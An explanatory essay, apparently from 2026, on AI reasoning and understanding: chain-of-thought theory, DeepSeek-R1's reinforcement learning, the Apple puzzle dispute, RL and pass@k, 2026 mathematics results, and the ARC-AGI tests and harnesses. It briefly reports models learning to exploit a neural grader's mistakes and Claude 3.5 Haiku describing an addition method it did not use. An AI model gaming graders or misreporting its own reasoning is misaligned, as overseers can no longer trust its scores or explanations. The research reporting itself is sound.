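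| About n² | The one-way streets as well. |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly P, which includes solving systems of linear equations. |

The "cannot" entries depend on conjectures that complexity theorists generally believe but have not proved. With no limit on the chain of thought, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains in an overview of these results. The proofs use the written tokens as a record of the machine's work. The network adds up the recorded moves to find the machine's position on its tape, and can then look up what the machine last wrote there.

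These constructions use a somewhat idealised transformer. For example, its attention averages over a chosen set of tokens and ignores the rest, and its numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the text. According to the summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Li and colleagues obtained a similar result with fixed precision, showing that a chain of thought lets a network of constant depth solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need more and more layers. A more serious limitation is that the theorems show only that suitable weights exist, and training might not find them. The theorems are also about multi-step computation, so they don't guarantee that even a long chain of thought is free of fallacies, or that the steps a model writes are the ones that lead to its answer.

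### Training on checkable answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes in detail how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to make good use of a chain of thought. The researchers started with a model that had only been through pre-training and trained it on mathematics, programming and logic problems whose answers a program can check. They did not first show it examples of human reasoning, because they suspected that these would limit what it tried. They called the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

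At each training step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. An attempt earned a reward for a correct final answer and another, with equal weight, for putting its working between the required markers. The training program then compared each attempt with the others at the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts, two of them right, and all eight follow the required format. The format reward is the same for every attempt, so it cancels out. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If only one attempt were right, its advantage would be +2.65, so a success gets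 more weight when it is rarer. If all eight were right, or all wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

The program uses the advantages to adjust the weights. For each attempt, let ρ be its probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones, and let A be its advantage. The program tries to increase the average of

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × D

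The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. When A is +1.73, making the attempt more probable raises the objective only until ρ reaches 1 + ε, and when A is −0.58, making it less probable raises the objective only until ρ reaches 1 − ε. This keeps a few lucky or unlucky attempts from changing the model too much. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving.

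DeepSeek's method compares each attempt's score with the group's average instead of using the value function that Sutskever favours. This takes less compute, but it also rewards any mistakes in a successful attempt.

On AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. The model's responses grew steadily longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point, it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when it reconsidered a step. When the researchers doubled the maximum response length late in training, both response length and accuracy jumped, as one would expect if the extra steps improved its answers.

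The model's written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for general use, the company added examples of readable reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. The researchers avoided using another neural network to grade the reasoning tasks because they had found that models learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. But a program that checks only the final answer fully rewards a bad argument that happens to reach it, so this training rewards valid inference only to the extent that it produces right answers.

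### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple claimed in *The Illusion of Thinking* that models trained in this way "still fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities". They tested the models on puzzles because a model may have seen the problems of a well-known mathematics test during training, and because an experimenter can make a puzzle larger without changing its rules.

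In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another using a third, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

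Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models on puzzles of different sizes, with and without a long chain of thought. They collected 25 attempts per model at each size and checked every move with a simulator. The models without a chain of thought did as well or better on small puzzles, but the chain of thought helped on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero either way. Accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, and for most models it collapsed at three pairs in River Crossing, which takes only 11 moves. As the models approached this point, they also began to write less, although they had much of their 64,000-token limit left. Giving them the algorithm did not help, even though following a method should be easier than finding one.

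Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by Claude Opus. Writing out a move takes about ten tokens, so the 32,767 moves for a 15-disk tower take about 330,000 tokens, five times the limit. Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that prints those moves, and reported very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but gave no exact figures and acknowledged that the sample was small. Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles.

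The Apple team removed the towers of more than 12 disks and the crossings with six or more pairs. They kept their conclusion, with some justification, because the models had already collapsed on smaller puzzles. A 12-disk solution fits within the output limit, and in the 10-disk puzzle the first wrong move typically came within the first 100 of 1,023 moves. Lawsen accepts that the models stopped well before the limit, and suggests they misjudge how much they can write. The short program is also weak evidence of reasoning, since the standard solution is probably in the training data.

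Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, so that length could not be the problem, and the model still struggled at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse and often moved disks back and forth indefinitely. In River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini could get 100 pairs across with a boat for four when given only solvable puzzles. Puzzles with four and five pairs and a boat for three were much harder for it, because few sequences of moves work. It had little trouble with a boat for two, which the Apple team had used for three pairs.

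A model's success rate on the Tower of Hanoi can collapse suddenly as disks are added, even if the model has not stopped reasoning. If it gets each move right 99% of the time, its chance of a perfect solution is 0.99³¹, or 73%, with five disks, but 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that failures on a version of the puzzle fit a gradual build-up of small random errors. The random choice of tokens does not explain all of these errors, because the Apple team found that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when it always picked the most likely token.

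If the errors are small and random, breaking up the task and taking votes should remove most of them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) did this for a 20-disk tower, with a separate call to the model for each step, and completed more than a million moves without a mistake. The method works less well on the checkers puzzle. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave models the solution strategy and found that most steps were easy, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few particular steps wrong more than half the time, so more votes would not help on those steps. Having the model work out several moves ahead often did help. With 13 checkers on each side, this raised o4-mini's success rate from zero with voting alone to 76%. The hard steps differed from model to model, so the difficulty probably isn't built into the puzzle.

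On this evidence, the Tower of Hanoi mainly measures how reliably a model carries out a multi-step computation. The Apple team were right that models were unreliable at this in early 2025, but that is little evidence of whether a model can find a method or draw a valid inference. River Crossing requires search, so it is a better test of the team's broader claim. Gemini's results suggest that the failure at three pairs was a weakness of the models the team chose.

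### Whether reinforcement learning creates new ability

The Apple team also mentioned the concern that reinforcement learning might only make these models better at using abilities they already had. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99%.

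Yue and colleagues tested open models with between 7 and 32 billion weights on mathematics problems, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

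Training can raise a model's average accuracy on one attempt while lowering its average pass@256. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises the first to 60% and lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 2% to 30%, but average pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%. The advantage formula makes such losses more likely. At a success rate of 2%, all eight attempts at a problem fail 85% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from that problem. Training on easier problems, meanwhile, can make the model less likely to try the approach that would have worked.

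A model with hundreds of attempts might guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest problems. They checked 25 problems from a school mathematics benchmark, all of which the base model rarely solved, and found at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of them. The base model was also quite likely to write the same solutions as the trained model. They concluded that the base model sets the limit on what this kind of training can achieve. Distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, raised the limit. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would also raise it.

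Several later papers dispute the conclusion. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during training. Other problems stopped being solvable, which hid the gain in the overall figure. Training only on the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. These results are direct evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning can never add anything.

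*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the order of training. Reinforcement learning improved both pass@1 and pass@32 when it started from a pre-trained model, but not when the model had already been trained on worked solutions to the same questions. This only partly answers Yue and colleagues, because their mathematics experiments also started from pre-trained models, and the base models sometimes needed more than 32 attempts to match those trained with reinforcement learning.

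The two sides may also disagree about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes a model better at steps it can already do, which lets it solve longer problems. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will solve a 50-step problem about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it will succeed about once in 13. The model has learned no new steps, but in practice it can now solve a problem that it couldn't before.

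Reinforcement learning can also make a model fail at problems that the base model solves occasionally. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tested a way to prevent this, and most of the benefit came from keeping those problems solvable, though the experiment covered only one family of models and two mathematics benchmarks. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed which answers a model gave but did not reshape its internal representations of arithmetic errors. This fits Yue's view, though only for arithmetic. Together, the studies support a weaker claim than Yue's: reinforcement learning mostly makes existing ability more reliable, sometimes eliminates rare successes, and occasionally adds to what a model can solve.

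### Mathematics in 2026

Research mathematics is a much harder test than any of these puzzles. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a set of problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on these and then solved the last one that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different versions of the set, but the corrections can hardly explain most of the difference.

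These problems have answers that a program can check, so a model could in principle reach the right answer by a faulty argument. Proofs are better evidence of valid inference. In February 2026 the First Proof challenge gave entrants a week to have their models solve ten research-level problems (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). OpenAI attempted all ten, and said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. In May OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane.

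OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August, presents results by an internal version of Astra on problems that had been open for at least ten years. The results came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Quartz (2026) reported that the proofs contained no "sorry", the word Lean users write where a step is missing. This is strong evidence that the proofs are valid, but a mathematician still has to check that each formal statement matches the original problem.

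It is also unclear how much of the work the model did and how often it fails. People prepared the manuscripts with its help. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as putting the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. The wording suggests a total for all ten, but Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, took it to mean the cost of each. Willison also noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried without success. A model that solves ten out of twelve open problems is very different from one that solves ten out of a thousand, though both would be far beyond the systems of 2024. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) says that Anthropic and Google have also reported advances.

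These results make it hard to argue that models only repeat reasoning they have seen, because nobody had published solutions to the ten problems. But they do not settle Yue's question. To repeat Yue's test on Astra, researchers would need the network as it was before reinforcement learning, which people outside OpenAI do not have.

In October OpenAI published another 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. Mathematicians will need some time to read the manuscripts.

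## What it means for an AI system to understand

Sutskever predicted that future systems would understand things from limited data, but he did not define understanding. Researchers use the word in at least four senses, and a system could understand that ice floats in some of them but not in others. In the first sense, the system's word "ice" refers to actual ice and is not only a symbol it has learned to place among other symbols. In the second, the system knows that ice floats because water expands when it freezes and so becomes less dense. In the third, it has a world model, an internal representation from which it can predict what will happen when somebody drops an ice cube into a glass of water. In the fourth, it is good at learning such facts from a few observations.

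The phrase "from limited data" suggests the last sense, efficient learning. Evidence for one sense is often poor evidence for another, so people can agree about what a model does but disagree about whether it understands.

### Words and the world

The philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that running a program can never be enough for understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he cannot read. He looks up the characters by their shape, copies out the reply the rulebook specifies, and passes it back. If the rules are good enough, the people outside can't tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he understands none of the conversation. A computer also handles symbols by their shape, so Searle concluded that it doesn't understand them either.

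Many critics replied that the system as a whole understands Chinese even though the man inside doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this answer relies on our intuitions about someone who can run an enormously complicated program in his head, and we have little reason to trust those intuitions. Other critics suggested putting the computer in a robot with cameras and arms. Searle thought the camera signals would just be more symbols.

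The Chinese room passes every behavioural test by assumption, so no behaviour could count as evidence of understanding in Searle's sense, and we can learn little from his argument about what AI systems will be able to do. He thought understanding depends on the causal powers of brains, so evidence of it would have to come from how a system is physically made.

*Climbing towards NLU* (Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, 2020) makes a claim that is easier to test: a system can't learn what words refer to from patterns in text alone. In its thought experiment, two people on separate islands talk through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages, though it has never seen anything on land. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It can manage small talk, but when a bear attacks the other person and she asks how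 to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what "bear" and "stick" refer to.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, usually something about the world outside language. Text contains only the expressions, so they conclude that a system trained on text alone can't learn meaning, however much text it gets. A system would show evidence of understanding in their sense if its training connected words to things and it could sensibly answer requests unlike any it had read. They gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, a message asking for help against a bear, and its advice was useless.

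The sensible advice current models give about bears doesn't by itself refute the octopus argument, because the web has plenty of advice about bears and the octopus had only two people's messages. The bigger difficulty is that the leading models no longer learn from text alone, since developers also train them on images. Bender and Koller argued that a model could not learn to execute Java programs from their text without any inputs and outputs, but in reinforcement learning on programming tasks, models now receive the results of running their code.

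### Grasping why

Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer surveyed the dispute in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (2023). They cite a 2022 poll of 480 researchers in language processing, in which 51% agreed and 49% disagreed that a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Mitchell and Krakauer think human understanding depends on concepts, mental models that let people predict, explain and imagine how things could have gone otherwise. A language model might do well on a test by using statistical shortcuts instead. One of their examples is BERT, an early language model that scored 77% on a test of which statement supports an argument, three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao found in 2019 that many of the answers could be predicted from words such as "not". When they rebalanced the test so that these words no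 longer helped, BERT did about as well as chance. Mitchell and Krakauer still suggest that using huge numbers of correlations might be a different mode of understanding, with its own strengths and limits.

Philosophers have described the understanding that the shortcuts lack. In Duncan Pritchard's example, a child learns from an adult that faulty wiring caused a house fire. The child knows why the house burned down but has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Alison Hills argues in *Understanding Why* (2016) that someone who understands an explanation can put it in their own words and, more importantly, use it to draw conclusions about similar cases. Somebody who understands why ice floats in water can work out that it will sink in pure alcohol, which is less dense than ice. A correct answer is good evidence of understanding only if the case is new to whoever is answering, and a model may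 have read about this exact demonstration.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, examined whether models that can explain a concept can also use it. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, write an example, or edit one. The failure rate was 55% for classification and 40% for the other two tasks, on a scale where random guessing scores 100%. For a yes-or-no question, 55% on this scale means a wrong answer a little over a quarter of the time.

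In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB poem rhymes alternate lines. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly answered that it didn't. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that such failures undermine the use of exams written for people to test models. A few questions are enough to test a student because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of familiar ways, and a student who avoids them all has probably understood it. If models misunderstand in other ways, they can pass the same exam without understanding the concept.

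The argument about exams is convincing, but the figures are less convincing as evidence about current models, because all seven models tested date from early 2025 or before. Rhyme is also an awkward test for a system that reads tokens rather than sounds. When the researchers asked models to judge examples they had just written, the rate of contradiction ranged from a few per cent to over 60 per cent, and models trained to reason had some of the lowest rates. Some of these failures may have come from answering too quickly, and further training may have reduced them.

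### World models inside networks

A model may give the right answers because it represents the situation, or because it has learned many separate rules of thumb. Looking inside the network can help researchers tell which.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million randomly generated games of Othello, written as lists of moves. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line. The researchers gave the model neither the board nor the rules, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

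They then trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts from the transformer's internal numbers whether each square is black, white or empty. It was wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for a probe on an untrained transformer. Information can be present in a network without affecting its output, so the researchers also changed the internal numbers to flip a disc's colour. The transformer's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Measured against the legal moves on that board, they contained about 0.1 errors on average, compared with 2.7 without the change. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the board was easier to read if the probe classified discs as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white.

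This was strong evidence that predicting sequences can produce a world model, at least of 64 squares with fixed rules. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested something harder in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). Kepler could predict the positions of planets without knowing about gravity, and Newton later explained the orbits by a force:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on orbits from 10 million simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should have needed only a few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly. They also used an algorithm to find the formula that best described its predictions,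 and the result was nonsensical and changed with the sample of solar systems. The network had learned to predict orbits, as Kepler did, without learning Newton's mechanics.

They generally give a network a small new task that depends only on the true state of the world, then see how it generalizes from a few example answers. Two different lists of Othello moves can lead to the same board, and a network that relies on the board should treat them alike. The Othello networks they tested also tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. Such a network keeps the distinctions it needs for its training task and loses much of the rest.

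The orbit network was small and its training had never rewarded it for representing forces, so its failure does not show that a large language model has learned no physics. Vafa and colleagues gave general models such as o3 some of the forces, and those models didn't recover Newton's law from the numbers either, though it was certainly in their training data. The result suggests that even near-perfect prediction is weak evidence that a system has learned the world model we would have chosen. Richens and colleagues provided a different kind of evidence in 2025, when they proved that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model.

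Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz use results like these in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) to distinguish three levels of understanding. A network has conceptual understanding when it uses the same representation for different appearances of one thing, such as a bridge's name in several languages and a description of the bridge. It understands the state of the world when it links such representations into facts and tracks changes, as the Othello network does with the board. It has principled understanding when one internal procedure replaces many separately memorised facts.

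Their example of the last is a small transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113, which wraps around as a clock does when nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. Its training data included under a third of the possible sums. It first memorised these and failed on the rest, but much later in training it got nearly all of those right too. It had learned to represent each number as a set of angles and to add numbers by adding their angles. This is hard to dismiss as memorisation, since most of the sums were not in the training data.

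Beckmann and Queloz stress that large models often run several mechanisms side by side, some principled and some crude. When Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found that one pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of carrying the one. So a model's explanation is poor evidence of which mechanism produced its answer. Having several mechanisms also means that a model with a good one for a task may still sometimes get its answer from a bad one. This would help explain how a model can define a rhyme and then fail to produce one.

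### Learning from little: Chollet's measure

None of this tells us how much data a system needed. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made this central in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He objected to measuring intelligence by skill, because a developer can buy any amount of skill at a particular task with enough training data or enough built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and what it has experienced. In a simplified form, his measure is the average over many tasks of

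(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is high when the test cases differ a lot from the practice cases. Prior knowledge is what the system already had that helps with the task, and experience is the useful new information it received while learning. The exact definition measures each quantity by the length of the shortest program that captures it. No algorithm can compute this length in general, so researchers have to use tests instead.

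In November 2025 Sutskever gave Patel an example that fits Chollet's formula well. One student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever said today's models are like the first student, but even more extreme. If both students reach the same skill and neither had any useful prior knowledge, the second learned 100 times as efficiently. But if both started with the equivalent of 1,000 hours of practice, the totals are 11,000 and 1,100, and the ratio is only 10. Chollet's measure therefore depends heavily on what counts as prior knowledge, and a person's prior knowledge is very hard to estimate.

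Sutskever and Patel also discussed this problem. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, but evolution may have given people an excellent head start in seeing and moving. Sutskever said that at five he could probably already recognise cars well enough to drive. He thought evolution could not explain why people learn mathematics and programming so well, because those skills are too recent. He concluded that people may have a better learning method. That is plausible, although our ancestors needed to plan, use tools and follow one another's intentions, and some of those abilities may help with programming.

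The difference in raw data is enormous. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023), Warstadt and colleagues estimate that a child has met fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Alibaba trained Qwen3, a family of open models from 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, the ratio is

27,000,000,000,000 / 100,000,000 = 270,000

A child who kept meeting words at that rate would need about 3.5 million years to get through the model's text.

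In his 2024 talk, transcribed in *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*, Sutskever said that our best learning algorithms need as many data points as a network has parameters, and that people do better. Qwen3's largest model was trained on about 150 tokens for each of its 235 billion parameters. The brain has perhaps 100 trillion connections, and a 13-year-old has encountered about one word for every million of them.

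These comparisons exaggerate the gap in some ways. A child also sees, hears and touches things, though blind children learn to talk too. Qwen3 covers 119 languages and far more facts than any child knows, and much of its training text must have been redundant for any one skill. But even if we divided the amount of text by a thousand to correct for this, the model would still have used 270 times as much as a child.

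### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published a set of puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, with his paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape. The puzzles assume only basic ideas about objects, counting and geometry, and each has a different rule, so memorising old solutions shouldn't help much.

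According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), most AI approaches scored below 20% on the puzzles until 2024. That December, a week after Sutskever's talk, a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5%.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses puzzles that each combine several rules. Untrained people can solve all of it, but the best entry in that year's contest, which limits computing power, scored 24%, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports. Within two years of its release, AI systems could solve most of it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 scored 90.4%. In the December 2026 contest results, Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% without internet access, and three other teams passed 85%, according to the winning team's press release,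 *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the aim, so the player has to explore, work out what counts as winning, and then do it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the score counts every action from the first encounter with a game, so wasted exploration costs as much as poor execution. *Schema* (2026), which tests a method for these games, sets out the formula. For a level that a typical first-time player finishes in h actions and the system finishes in a actions, the score is

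min(1.15, (h/a)²)

A system that takes ten times as many actions as a person gets 1% for the level instead of 10%. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count more. Suppose a system completes the first three levels of a five-level game, matching the human action count on the first two and taking twice as many actions on the third. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 25%. Fast play on some levels can make up for slow play on others, but the game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, here 6/15, or 40%.

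Only actions in the game count toward the score. A model may reason for any length of time between moves, so the score measures how much experience of a game it needs, not how much computation.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored under 1%, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* noted that GPT-5.6 Sol later scored nearly 20 times as much as GPT-5.5, which was about three months older. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, announced the latest results on 4 December, and Faisal (2026) reported them in *ARC Prize 2026*.

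| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public ones. Many people give up or take more actions than the baseline, and the squared penalty lowers their scores too.

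### Why one model got two scores

A harness is the software that connects a model to a game. It shows the model the current grid, passes on the model's move, and controls what the model can still see at the next move. The difference between GPT-6 Astra's two scores comes mainly from what each harness preserved.

Under the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes and loses its private reasoning after every action. The Provider Adapter returns that reasoning to the model in a form that outsiders can't read, and has the conversation compacted into a summary when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each level of reasoning effort. At the maximum level, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter, while its well-known 99.9% score came from a lower level.

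OpenAI had complained about the problem in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). At the time, the official harness made GPT-5.6 Sol interpret the game from scratch at every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold only about 42 grids, and the model could lose the record of its early experiments before it had used what it learned from them. With reasoning retained and compaction enabled, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

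Memory of past reasoning may not fully explain the gain. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". If Astra did no private reasoning at that setting, the adapter had little to preserve, and the gain must have come from something else, perhaps a better record of the game. ARC Prize reports only runs with both features, so its results can't separate their effects.

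A harness can also contain the understanding that the test is supposed to measure. The Decoder reported that in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Chollet therefore rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The adapter seems to be allowed under this rule.

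The standard score is better for comparing companies' models, but the adapter score is arguably fairer for comparing a model with people, because the human testers did not forget their thoughts after every move. Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% come from different harnesses, so they should not be compared, as they were in many headlines. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

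With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person or better. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

Astra's notes also suggest how it did this. For each game, it invented a shorthand that recorded where objects were, what the controls did and which moves should follow. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze with guards, then programs to model combat and the guards' patrols, and another to check its predictions against what it saw. Together, these programs formed an explicit world model, which Astra built during the game from a small amount of experience.

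### Whether models still generalise worse than people

Sutskever told Patel that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people", and he called this the most fundamental problem. In his example, a model asked to fix a bug introduces a second one, and when the user points that out, it brings back the first. Earlier, in 2024, when asked whether language models can reason about cases unlike their training data, he said that they could to some degree, but probably not as well as people. He added that standards for generalisation had risen enormously, because the word once meant only that a sentence was not word for word in the data.

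Sutskever's 2025 statement no longer looks right as a claim about picking up a new game. Astra had never seen the semi-private games, and it learned most of them from less experience than people needed. It cost far more, at about $340 a game for the 99.9% run if the total is spread over the 55 semi-private games, compared with about $13 for a human attempt, but Sutskever's claim was about data.

The result is much weaker evidence about learning from scratch. ARC-AGI-3 counts Astra's actions within a game but not the trillions of tokens and the practice tasks it was trained on beforehand. Chollet's formula would count whatever in that training helps with such games, as prior knowledge or as experience, and Astra's efficiency would look far lower. People also start with a lifetime of experience, but they have read much less text.

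Work on small models shows how far current methods get without that head start. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, but only 7% in ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. A good learner may therefore not need to train on the whole internet, at least for puzzles of one kind.

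These results also raise doubts about the tests. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program that uses no neural network and searches for the shortest rule that fits a puzzle's examples. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle. The program is an efficient learner in Chollet's sense, but few people would say it understands anything in Searle's sense. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about general AI, warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

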